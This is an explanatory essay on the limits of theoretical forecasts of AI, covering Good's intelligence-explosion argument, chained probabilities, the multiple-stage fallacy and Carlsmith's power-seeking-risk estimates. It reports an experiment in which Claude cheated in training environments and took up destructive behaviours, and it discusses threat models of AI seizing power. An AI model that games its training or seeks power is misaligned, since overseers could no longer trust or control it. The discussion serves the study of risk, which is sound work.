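# Unknown unknowns, imperfect reasoning and the limits of theoretical predictions of AI capabilities

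## What the dispute is about

Some forecasters study artificial intelligence by extending measured trends, collecting expert opinions, or building models of causes and checking the parts against data. Others reason from general premises about intelligence and research to conclusions about systems that nobody has built yet. A forecast deduced this way, without testing the intermediate steps against real systems, is a purely theoretical prediction. Many of the best-known claims about transformative AI (AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did) began as predictions of this kind, and researchers disagree about how much confidence they deserve. Critics argue that long deductions about unfamiliar systems go wrong in ways their authors cannot see. Defenders argue that past trends don't reveal an abrupt change in advance, so theory can be the only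 source of warning.

The standard example takes three lines:

1. AI systems can improve AI research.
2. Better AI systems improve it faster.
3. Therefore the capability of AI systems will at some point rise abruptly.

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good published an argument, based on no measurements, that machines could bring about an "intelligence explosion". He reasoned that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so the explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

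In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) stated Good's argument more carefully, numbering the premises so that an opponent can see exactly what to deny. The premises are that (1) there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, (2) soon after, there will be AI more intelligent than any human, and (3) soon after that, there will be AI as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Chalmers qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, disinclination or active prevention. He also states an assumption that Good left implicit, that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems.

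The conclusion does not follow from the two premises in the short version, even if everyone accepts them. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, considers capability, A, growing at a rate proportional to A^p. Premise 2 requires only that p be greater than zero. If p is ½, capability grows roughly as the square of time, which is faster every year but not an explosion. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is above 1, the curve has a vertical asymptote at a finite date. Ord also includes a quantity that most models leave out, the generation time, which is how long one trip around the feedback loop takes. If that time never falls below some minimum, there can be no vertical asymptote, however large the improvement on each trip, though growth can still be extremely fast. Anyone who concludes "abruptly" from the two premises is therefore also assuming a growth law and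 a generation time. These are hidden assumptions, meaning premises that an argument needs but does not state.

### Ways of predicting AI

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) sorts forecasts by method: causal models, non-causal models, philosophical arguments, expert judgement, non-expert judgement and the "outside view", which means predicting that a case will go the same way as similar past cases. Most real forecasts mix several of these. Good's argument is a philosophical one, though it could also be called a causal model whose parts nobody had checked. The differences between the methods are clearest when several are applied to Good's own question.

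Trend extrapolation projects a measured pattern forward without explaining its causes, and it gives no guidance if the pattern changes. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is the classic case. For AI research, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) mentions tentative extrapolations that suggest AI systems will handle months-long research projects by mid-2028.

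A tested causal model also starts from causes, but researchers measure its parts. Chan and colleagues begin with Good's loop, in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and that workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. They then list four frictions that slow the loop. Ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and some processes take time, such as training runs that can last three months or more. Economists quantify the first friction with r, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress fades if r is below 1, continues at the same rate if r is 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 across three subfields of AI. If r stayed at those levels and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold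 within about a year and a half.

That is a good deal more than Good had, and it is still thin. The estimates of r rest on limited data and stylised assumptions, the evidence on computing power is mixed, and Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much time-consuming processes would slow things down. They judge that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it. (A threshold is a value of some quantity at which a system's behaviour changes in kind.)

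Expert judgement fills the gaps where an argument is not rigorous. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies expert judgement to Good's question, and describes self-improving AI as having gone from philosophical speculation to an active research priority. Years of work in a field can give people a feel for it that outsiders lack. However, Armstrong and colleagues found no visible difference between experts and non-experts in their predictions of dates.

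### The case against purely theoretical prediction

The critics' reasoning also fits in a few lines:

1. Every step in the chain of inference is uncertain.
2. The concepts in it fit real systems only roughly.
3. Some factors that will affect the outcome are missing.
4. No test corrects the reasoning along the way.
5. Therefore the prediction deserves less confidence than it seems to earn.

Good's argument shows what each premise means in practice. It is uncertain whether AI systems can do all of AI research or only most of it. The argument also treats "intelligence" as one quantity, although the word covers different skills. The three-line version leaves out all four frictions. Researchers have since identified them, so they are now known unknowns, which are factors that forecasters know about but whose size is uncertain. Factors that nobody has identified yet are unknown unknowns.

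The argument depends heavily on its fourth premise. Engineers also reason in long chains about things that nobody has built, but they test components as they go, so they usually catch a mistake at the second step before they reach the ninth. A purely theoretical prediction has no such tests, so an early mistake affects every later conclusion that depends on it.

Three critics recur in this debate. In his 2023 essay *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere distrusts chains of reasoning that use imprecise concepts. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Vet Abstractions* that people should test abstractions on examples before trusting them, and calls this his main criticism of discussions of AI risk. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, objects in *The Adolescence of Technology*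 (2026) to conceptual arguments with hidden assumptions.

None of the critics dismisses the subject. Sempere was reacting to estimates such as an 80% chance of catastrophe by 2070, which he thought were probably wrong, and his own estimate was about 10%. The critique's conclusion is about how confident anyone should be, and a prediction can deserve a lot of confidence even if it deserves less than its author gives it.

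The critique has roots in the work of David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. Hume held that we learn about cause and effect from experience, and that we cannot work out what a thing will cause by examining our idea of it. In geometry, by contrast, one can prove a theorem about the angles of a triangle without measuring any triangles. "A sufficiently intelligent machine would rapidly improve itself" is a causal claim, though it sounds like a theorem. On Hume's view, only experience could support it, and nobody has experience of such a machine. The closest available evidence is experience of existing AI systems, so a Humean gives that far more weight than any deduction.

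In his essay "Of Commerce", Hume warned people making plans not to "connect too long a chain of consequences together", because something was sure to happen that would upset the reasoning. His *History of England* also gives the impression that outcomes which look like the work of a few far-sighted individuals in fact depended on markets, climate, customs and luck, in combinations that no contemporary could have worked out.

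The Humean argument probably reaches further than most critics would like. Hume also argued that reason cannot prove that the future will resemble the past, which trend extrapolation assumes. Theorists also seldom work from reason alone. Engineers plotted the course of the first Moon rocket before launch, using laws that experience had confirmed elsewhere. The strength of a theoretical prediction therefore depends on where its premises got their support and whether that support carries over to the new case. Since reason alone cannot establish whether AI will change abruptly or gradually, the Humean argument widens the range of futures one should take seriously, including some alarming ones.

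### The case for it

The defenders' argument is shorter:

1. Some systems change in kind at a threshold, and measurements taken below the threshold do not reveal it.
2. People can sometimes understand the mechanism of such a change before it operates.
3. Therefore theory can give warning when data cannot.

A discontinuity is a jump far above what the earlier trend would give, so extrapolating that trend does not predict it. For example, a small amount of uranium does nothing remarkable, but a large amount packed densely enough sustains a nuclear reaction. Someone who had only kept records of small amounts would have no reason to expect that reaction.

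Ord gives a mathematical reason to take the first premise seriously for AI. Outside the simplest growth law, returns measured over a finite period cannot show whether a process will explode, because the answer depends on how the growth law behaves at levels nobody has reached. Suppose a measure of capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. Under the simplest law, these rising growth rates would point to a vertical asymptote. But if the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, growth would be enormous and there would be no asymptote. Better data would not remove this ambiguity without an explanation of what drives the growth.

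Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime theorist of AI risk, is the best-known defender. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* starts from Good's paragraph and examines what returns a mind would get from using its intelligence to improve itself. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, holds an intermediate position. In the discussion under *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, Steinhardt guesses that people in the field base their predictions on about 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy, and recommends a split closer to half and half.

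The two arguments are compatible as stated, because a theory can be the only available source of warning and still deserve little confidence. The two sides disagree about the defenders' second premise. To understand a mechanism that has never operated, a theorist needs concepts that fit it and a fairly complete list of the factors that matter, and the critics doubt that AI theorists usually have either. Whether they do depends on the mechanism, so no general argument settles the question.

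### Method, capability and behaviour

How much people expect from AI does not determine which side of this dispute they take, and Amodei is the clearest example. He defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone on a task for days or weeks, with enough computing power to run millions of copies. Early in 2026 he saw a decent chance of such a system arriving within one or two years and a very strong chance within the next few.

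Amodei bases this forecast on trends. Anthropic's founders were among the first to track the scaling laws, which describe how AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power and training. Three years before the essay, AI systems struggled with elementary-school arithmetic and could barely write a line of code. By the time Amodei wrote it, some of the strongest engineers he knew were handing over nearly all their coding to AI. If the exponential improvement continues, he argues, AI will overtake people at essentially everything within a few years. He grants that it may not continue, and that many of the effects on society could lag the technology by some years. The evidence is also limited because the scaling laws cover skills that researchers can measure, while the forecast includes skills they can't measure.

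Amodei also invokes Good's loop. AI already speeds up the building of the next generation of AI at Anthropic, and he thought it might be one or two years from doing the job autonomously. Unlike Good's version, this loop is already running and people can measure it. According to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues report, AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. So a critic and a defender of theoretical prediction may expect much the same future but disagree about what justifies expecting it.

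Amodei criticizes first-principles reasoning most sharply when it is used to predict how AI systems will behave. He writes that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world if it chose to, and he treats whether it would choose to as the key question. That question is about behaviour rather than capability, and scaling laws for skills do not answer it. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers told Claude not to cheat in training environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated anyway, then took up various other destructive behaviours. The researchers remedied this by telling it that cheating was welcome. It is hard to imagine anyone deducing that from premises about goals and incentives.

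Theory about behaviour can still be useful. Amodei rejects the claim that advanced AI will inevitably seek power, but accepts that systems this hard to predict could become dangerous in some way. In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues took a similar view of Steve Omohundro's paper on "AI drives", which predicted that AI systems in general would show certain potentially dangerous behaviours. They thought the paper was much better as a warning of what could happen than as a statement of what must happen.

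Good's prediction is about more than capability. He starts from the premise that an ultraintelligent machine *could* design better machines and concludes that an intelligence explosion *would* follow. Chalmers noticed this gap and included disinclination in his list of defeaters, because the machines, or the people in charge of them, might be able to take the next step but decide against it.

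## How errors accumulate along a chain of inference

Chalmers numbered the three premises of Good's argument, which makes it easier to calculate how sure a reader can be of all of them together. If she is 90% sure of the first, 90% sure of the second given the first, and 90% sure of the third given the first two, she can be only about 73% sure of all three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729).

### The multiplication rule

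This calculation follows from the definition of conditional probability. The probability of B given A, or P(B | A), is the fraction of A's probability in which B holds as well:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives the rule for two steps:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

Treating "A and B" as a single event and adding a further step C gives the rule for three:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

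The same move extends the rule to any number of steps. It holds whether or not the steps influence one another, as long as each probability takes the earlier steps for granted. For a chain of equally reliable steps it gives these results:

| Probability of each step, given the earlier ones | Probability that all ten steps hold | Length at which the chain has probably broken |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 69 steps |
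| 0.95 | 0.60 | 14 steps |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 7 steps |

Hardly anyone can tell by introspection whether they are 95% or 99% sure of a claim about machines that nobody has built. Over ten steps, that difference separates 60% from 90%. (These are probabilities that every step holds. The conclusion may still be true for some other reason if a step fails, so they are minimums for the conclusion itself.)

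Steps in a real argument often hold or fail for the same reasons. Suppose all ten steps of an argument use the same idea of intelligence, which has a 90% chance of fitting real systems, and every step holds if the idea fits and fails if it doesn't. The whole chain then has a 90% chance of holding, the same as any single step, because once one step holds, the other nine are certain to hold. Multiplying ten factors of 0.90 would give 35%, which is wrong because the multiplication rule uses the probability of each step given the earlier ones.

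Most arguments fall somewhere between those extremes. Suppose a theorist has an even chance of understanding the subject. Each of her steps has a 0.99 probability of holding if she does and 0.81 if she doesn't. Any one step still has a probability of 0.90, but the probability that all ten hold is 0.51. Each step that holds is some evidence that she understands the subject, so the probability that the tenth step holds, given that the first nine did, rises to 0.96.

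Dependence between steps can also weaken a chain. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimate the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less will exist by 2043. They multiply ten conditional probabilities, ranging from 16% to 95%, and get 0.4%. They give a 70% chance to each of two later steps, that regulation doesn't derail progress and that war doesn't. They think success at the earlier steps makes these two harder, because governments will be more inclined to regulate, and rivals more inclined to attack, once AI threatens jobs and the balance of power.

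### Noise and bias in numerical chains

Errors accumulate differently when a chain passes along a quantity, such as the computing power that a task needs. Suppose an estimate is the product of nine factors, each of which could be three times too high or too low. On a logarithmic scale the factors add, and each contributes one "threefold" of error, up or down. If the errors are independent, many of them cancel. Their variances add, so the typical total is the square root of nine, or three threefolds, and the estimate is uncertain by a factor of 3³ = 27. If all nine errors go in the same direction, the estimate is wrong by a factor of 3⁹, about 19,700.

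Noise therefore grows with the square root of the number of factors, while bias grows with the number itself. A fairly small bias produces as large an error as a lot of noise: nine factors that are each 44% too high give a result about 27 times too high. Such bias can arise without dishonesty if one consistently optimistic or pessimistic person makes all nine estimates.

The 16% in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's list comes from a chain of this kind. They use the human brain to estimate how much computing an AGI would need, and think it 80% likely that the requirement is within four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of the brain's. They estimate that current hardware is about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than the brain and expect it to gain no more than about two within 15 years. An AGI could then be as cheap as a person only if it needed about a thousandth of the brain's computing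 or less. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the probability of that is about 17%, close to their 16%.

Suppose the hardware gap is really four orders of magnitude and progress will cover three. Both original estimates were then off by a factor of ten in the same direction, and correcting them raises the probability to about 37%. If the errors had gone in opposite directions, they would have cancelled out and the probability would not have changed.

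### Why long proofs hold up

Mathematicians construct some of the longest deductions, and people trust the results more than almost anything else. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, trace the puzzle of how this trust can be justified back to Hume. If a mathematician makes an error at one step in a thousand, a proof of more than 700 steps is more likely than not to contain one. Mathematicians do make errors, and Henri Poincaré described himself as "absolutely incapable of adding without mistakes".

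Viteri and DeDeo studied 48 proofs that mathematicians had built with Coq, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. One was a proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. Even the truncated version they analysed had 12,407 claims. If those claims formed a single chain and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them were right would be about four in a million.

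Part of the explanation is that other people can check each step of a mathematical proof separately. The rules specify exactly what follows from what, so a second mathematician, or a program like Coq, can accept or reject a step without considering whether the theorem is true. This lowers the error rate at every step. If checkers catch 99 mistakes out of 100, the rate falls from one error in a thousand steps to one in 100,000, and the chance that a 700-step proof is sound rises from about 50% to over 99%.

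Checking a step can also be much easier than writing the chain. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes incorrect AI-written proofs that often fail at trivial steps. GPT-5.2 made an invalid step in one of these proofs, but when the researchers later showed it that step separately, it rejected the step and rated the error as trivial.

Viteri and DeDeo point out that most proofs are networks rather than chains, because they return to the same claims from different directions. If each step has a 1% chance of error, a single chain of 20 steps fails about 18% of the time, but two independent ten-step arguments for the same claim both fail less than 1% of the time. *Noisy Deductive Reasoning* (2020) gives a Bayesian version of this point, in which each further line of proof raises the probability of a result, provided that mathematicians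 would be more likely to accept that line if the result were true. A conclusion can also support its premises. People are surer that 1 + 1 = 2 than they are of the axioms from which logicians derive it, so the derivation gives them a reason to trust the axioms.

Viteri and DeDeo modelled how confident a reader would become while moving through such a network. With a 1% error rate at each step, the reader's confidence in the final theorem exceeded 99.9% for many of the proofs. But the model describes belief, and false beliefs can support each other as well as true ones can. Viteri and DeDeo also ran it on Spinoza's *Ethics*, a seventeenth-century attempt to deduce a whole philosophy from axioms in the style of Euclid. Confidence averaged about 91%, which was the lowest figure in the collection but still far higher than the confidence most philosophers would have in Spinoza's conclusions.

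So a large set of interconnected arguments about AI is reassuring only to the extent that the arguments are independent of one another. Sempere gives a reason to discount their number. He writes that a small, intelligent community has spent a lot of time producing convincing arguments about AGI, and that no community has spent as much effort looking for arguments against.

Few steps in an argument about AI can be checked as rigorously as a proof in Coq. Developers can now measure whether AI systems help with AI research, as Good's argument requires, and the estimates of returns to research effort partly test whether better systems speed up that research. There is no test yet of whether the acceleration would continue far beyond human ability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders can compare their hardware estimate with long-run trends and the physics of semiconductors, and they can estimate the rate of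 severe depressions from history, but they have no past cases from which to estimate the chance of war given AGI.

Testing a step by experiment is also less conclusive than verifying it with a proof-checker. A verified inference stays valid, but an experiment on a current AI system is evidence about that system, and the later steps of the argument usually concern very different systems. The argument's terms are less precise than those of a formal proof, so two people may disagree about whether a step has passed the test.

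### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks that people who estimate an event's probability by breaking it into stages and multiplying tend to get answers that are far too low. In 2016 he was calling this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was an August 2015 forecast by Nate Silver, a statistician known for predicting elections, who gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver reasoned that Trump would have to survive six stages. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, lists them as "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, and multiplying those six chances gives 1 in 64, a little under 2%.

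By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets gave him about 75%. Yudkowsky identifies three errors behind estimates like this:

1. Forecasters multiply probabilities that do not take the earlier stages for granted. Silver was probably picturing the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates, when he should have been picturing a Trump who had already won the early contests. Even people who know the rule find it hard to adjust far enough, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through one.
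2. Forecasters overlook other routes to the outcome, so some of the stages they list may be unnecessary. Trump collected enough delegates in the fifth stage that there was no convention fight for him to survive in the sixth.
3. People favour middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages will make anything look unlikely. A motivated sceptic will be tempted to keep adding to it.

Avoiding middling probabilities is uncomfortable. To match the market, a forecaster would have had to give Trump about an 80% chance of collecting enough delegates and then a 90% chance at the convention, which sounds reckless to anyone who has read about overconfidence. But in the ten-step chain above, someone who should say 0.99 at each step and cautiously says 0.90 turns a 90% conclusion into a 35% one. Yudkowsky says he has never reasoned in this multi-step style and advises others not to.

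Silver's forecast is weaker evidence than it first appears. Events with a 2% probability happen one time in fifty. Yudkowsky also concedes that it was too late to register his disagreement in advance and that a low starting estimate might not have been crazy. The market price counts against Silver's estimates for the last two stages, but not against his total. He would still have arrived at 2% if he had given Trump 40% at each of the first four stages and 75% for the last two together.

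The third error, the pull toward middling probabilities, fits Allyn-Feuer and Sanders better. They admit that a framework which multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they defend themselves against the other two charges, ignoring parallel paths and using unconditional probabilities. Their ten factors have a geometric mean of about 58%. If it had been 79%, the same framework would have given about 10%.

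### In defence of stages

Yudkowsky's other target was Jeff Kaufman, a blogger who had used a staged model to estimate how likely cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, was to work. Yudkowsky called the model an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the multiple stage fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) answers him point by point. He replies that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote had explained, and that he saw only one significant path to revival, since he gave physical revival without computer emulation less than a 0.1% chance. He also says that he had wanted cryonics to work and that, before building the model, he had set a probability above which he would sign up.

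Kaufman grants some of the criticism. He agrees that it is hard to imagine having watched a string of surprises come true, and that this is a reason to take staged predictions less seriously. His first version also had so many categories of "other" trouble that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, and he cut them down in a later version.

He then asks whether the method generally helps or hurts, and notes that Yudkowsky has offered only two examples. The only other example he can name is the conversion funnel, in which a business estimates what share of people will get through each step towards a result such as a purchase. Breaking the process into steps works a lot better there than guessing the overall rate. He invites readers to send more examples. But funnels are well suited to the method, because businesses can measure each step and correct the estimate within weeks.

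Forecasting tournaments offer somewhat broader support. According to *Book Review: Superforecasting* (2016), on the blog Slate Star Codex, the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project tended to break a problem into pieces. In a discussion under one of Kaufman's Facebook posts, someone who had made predictions for the project recalled that its top forecasters used this method all the time. But most of their questions resolved soon enough for them to learn from the results, which isn't true of a forecast for 2070.

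A commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked whether the fallacy is breaking an event into stages or making the mistakes that Yudkowsky lists. Breaking an event into stages would be an odd thing to call a fallacy, because the multiplication rule is a theorem. The method gives the right answer when the inputs are right, so the dispute is about whether people can supply the right inputs.

A more recent exchange shows how hard that is. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimated the chance that misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours) will kill everyone or take control from humanity. He gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents, 70% that ordinary training aligns them anyway, 70% that better methods succeed if it doesn't, 60% that people shut the systems down after a near miss, and 20% that the systems can't defeat humanity. Multiplying the chances that each of these does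 not happen gives 2.6%. In passages quoted in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, he says he explicitly conditioned each stage on the failure of the others. He also distinguishes his case from Silver's, arguing that a Trump who has passed three stages will very likely pass the rest, whereas AI that is misaligned by default may still be fixable.

That contrast is fair, but it doesn't fully justify the numbers. If ordinary training has failed to align AI, the problem is probably harder than he thought, and that should lower his confidence in the better methods. He gives both 70%, and lowering the second to 40% would double his total to about 5%.

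### Many routes to the same place

The opposite of a conjunctive argument, which needs every step to hold, is a disjunctive argument, in which any one of several routes is enough. If the routes are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is one minus the product of their chances of failing. Ten routes with a 10% chance of success each give 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The remaining 35% is the chance that all ten fail, which is the same as the chance that every step holds in the ten-step chain.

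Each error on Yudkowsky's list has a counterpart in arguments that add up many routes to an outcome. Someone reluctant to give any single route a probability below 10% can make almost any outcome look likely by listing enough routes. The essay replying to Bentham's Bulldog parodies this kind of argument by giving humanity a seemingly generous 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each year of the next century, which compounds to a 63% chance of extinction. The calculation keeps the yearly risk fixed, even though survival until 2092 would be strong evidence about how dangerous 2093 will be.

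Routes can also depend on the same uncertain premise. If all ten of the 10% routes require a premise that has a 40% chance of being true, the probability that at least one route holds cannot exceed 40%, even if more routes that require the same premise are added. If the ten routes are otherwise independent, that probability is about 38%.

Some of the most confident predictions about AI rest on a claim of disjunction, meaning that any one of several things would be enough to make them true. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that AI could quickly outperform people in science and engineering because any one of many advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would suffice. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argues similarly about the consequences in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), which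 holds that most of the possible outcomes are ruinous and that avoiding them means keeping to a narrow course. Both claims could be right, but a list of advantages establishes the first claim only if at least one advantage is enough by itself, and the same obstacle, such as slow experiments, could hold back all of them.

### Carlsmith and Soares

The best test of the two readings is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2022). Carlsmith asks how likely it is that AI systems will seek power in ways nobody intended and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be. He breaks the question into six premises, each conditional on the ones before. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, and the forecaster Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review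 of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, gave their own probabilities for the same premises.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build capable, planning, strategically aware AI at a feasible cost | 65% | 85% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 90% | 75% |
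| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 90% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% | 80% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **69%** | **30%** |

Carlsmith is uncertain about his figure. It ranges from about 1% to 40% when he uses low and high estimates for the premises, and his central estimate varies from 1% to 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He also names three ways the method could mislead him, which closely match the errors Yudkowsky describes, and he agrees that his premises give only a lower bound. He replies that a short argument can also mislead, by hiding how many things have to be true. He tried a three-premise version, which again gave 5%, but he had adjusted his probabilities to be consistent, so the agreement is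 not an independent check.

Soares suspects that the structure of Carlsmith's argument produced his 5% estimate. People who try to sound reasonably uncertain drift towards 50% at each step, so their overall estimate for an argument with n steps drifts towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of the two. Carlsmith had also restated his case as a list of ways for things to go well, but Soares points out that such a list is disjunctive: any one item is enough, so the estimate drifts towards 63 in 64. He would rather see a conjunctive argument for survival, in which several conditions must all hold. For example, if humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture, and these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%.

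Carlsmith replies that this version depends on an unexamined claim that humanity needs all three, since some worlds with less than 20 years to prepare surely survive. He thinks arguments have a "true conjunctiveness" that a good breakdown should capture. For example, the prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them is true only if every part is true. Where one cause drives several stages, he would make that cause a premise. For Trump, the premise might be that he was a very effective campaigner.

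The method seems to explain only a small part of the disagreement between Soares and Carlsmith. Soares got 77% from the three-premise version and 69% from the six-premise one, so doubling the number of steps lowered his estimate by eight percentage points, while he and Carlsmith were more than 60 points apart. This is a lenient test of the method, though, because multiplying probabilities that are already near 100% lowers the result only a little. Soares took the gap between him and Carlsmith to mean that they disagreed about the substance. In the table, his total is about 13 times Carlsmith's, and two premises (the difficulty of building safe systems and the growth from serious damage to total loss of control) account for a factor of more than five. Splitting the question into premises therefore showed where much of their disagreement lay.

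Lifland objects that Carlsmith's six premises can lead readers to imagine a particular system, or set of systems, going wrong, and to miss that safety requires a world in which no developer deploys a system that disempowers humanity. If such a world is hard to reach, very high probabilities for the later premises may be justified. Lifland gets 30% from Carlsmith's premises and predicts a 35–40% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by any route.

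The argument for AI risk is conjunctive at some stages and disjunctive at others, so either label is of little use unless the stage is specified. A catastrophe of the kind Carlsmith describes requires that someone build the systems, that the systems seek power and that people fail to stop them, whatever route it takes. Each requirement can be met in many ways, because there are many developers, many kinds of system and many chances for a safeguard to fail. Predictions of capability have the same structure. Any of several advantages might let AI surpass human researchers, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast also requires cheap computation, robots and enough factories to make the chips.

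When a careful breakdown gives a low estimate, Sempere suggests putting some probability on the method being biased and some on the subject really being conjunctive. If correcting for bias would raise Carlsmith's 5% to 20%, for example, someone who thinks the two explanations equally likely would estimate 12.5%. Sempere leans towards the conjunctive explanation, and he complains of social pressure in his circle to treat Soares's objection as having settled the question.

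## Imprecise concepts and hidden assumptions

Carlsmith, Soares and Lifland gave each premise a probability of being true, but many statements about AI are neither quite true nor quite false, because words such as "intelligence" and "goal" fit real systems only roughly. Reasoning from roughly true statements can lead to a completely false conclusion. For example, "birds can fly" is nearly true, because more than 99% of bird species can fly. Together with "penguins are birds", it implies that penguins can fly, which is false of all penguins.

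In geometry, one can calculate the size of such an error. The angles of a triangle on a flat surface add up to exactly 180°. On the curved surface of the Earth, a triangle with sides of 100 kilometres exceeds that total by only about 0.006°, but the excess grows with the triangle's area. A triangle that runs from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around the equator and back to the pole has three right angles, which add up to 270°. Someone who had only drawn small triangles would have good reason to trust the theorem. Rereading the proof would not reveal the problem, because the proof is valid and the mistake is in treating a nearly flat surface as flat.

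Many arguments about AI concern idealised objects, such as a perfect reasoner or an agent with a single goal. Even if the logic of such an argument is faultless, its conclusion may not hold for the systems people build.

### Sempere's distrust of the concepts

Sempere points out that MIRI and others began their work in the 2000s and imagined AI that doesn't much resemble today's deep learning. The early arguments that influenced him most seemed to be based on two models. One was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal reasoner that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives more weight to the simpler ones and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it. The other was a far stronger version of Eurisko, a program from around 1980 that discovered rules of thumb and could revise its own rules.

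He thinks this was a good way to come up with things that could go wrong, but not to show that they will. He lists worries that fit a formidable Eurisko but may not apply by default to near-term systems, including alien values, a desire for total domination, convergence to a utility function, very competent scheming and self-improvement. Some of these probably carry over to deep learning, but he isn't sure which ones or how far, so he lowers his probabilities.

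The older arguments about self-improvement pictured one program editing its own code. At Anthropic, copies of Claude do a growing share of the work of building the next Claude, under human supervision. Both count as self-improvement, and Good's loop can occur in both cases. But a conclusion drawn from the older picture, such as that the program will check that each edit preserves its goals, doesn't automatically apply to a model that helps a company train its successor.

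Sempere's example comes from economics. Followers of Henry George, a nineteenth-century American writer, want governments to raise all their revenue from a tax on the value of land, excluding the buildings on it. They argue that nobody can change the supply of land, and that the value of a bare site does not depend on what its owner does. A tax on that value therefore gives the owner no reason to behave differently, whereas a tax on income discourages work. The argument seems sound and has persuaded many people, but officials have to measure what each site would be worth without its buildings, and they may do it badly.

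He also cites an objection from the economist David Friedman. As he understands it, the tax rewards owners for the difference their improvements make given what everyone else does, but it would be more efficient to reward their Shapley value, which is what a participant adds on average over all the orders in which the participants could have joined. Suppose that either of two neighbours could build a station that adds $10 million to the value of a district, and that a second station would add nothing. If both build, neither station makes a difference given the other, so the tax would reward neither neighbour, although each neighbour's Shapley value is $5 million.

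The premise about owners also fails in a simpler way. If one person owns two adjacent plots, building a good hotel on one raises the other's site value and therefore its tax. These problems don't make a land tax a bad idea, and it may still distort decisions less than an income tax. But the tax causes some inefficiency, of unknown size, when it was supposed to cause none. The case for it was already more than a century old when Friedman made his objection.

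Sempere is also careful with the term "AGI". Forecasters need a definition precise enough to settle a bet, but AI might meet that definition without changing the world as much as the term suggests. People might adapt, as they did to electricity and the internet.

He was reacting to his own "imperfectly digested" understanding of views from between 2016 and 2019, and he admits that perhaps nobody holds them now. His complaint, if correct, weakens the support for predictions built on badly fitting concepts, but it doesn't support the opposite predictions.

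### From the limit to the near future

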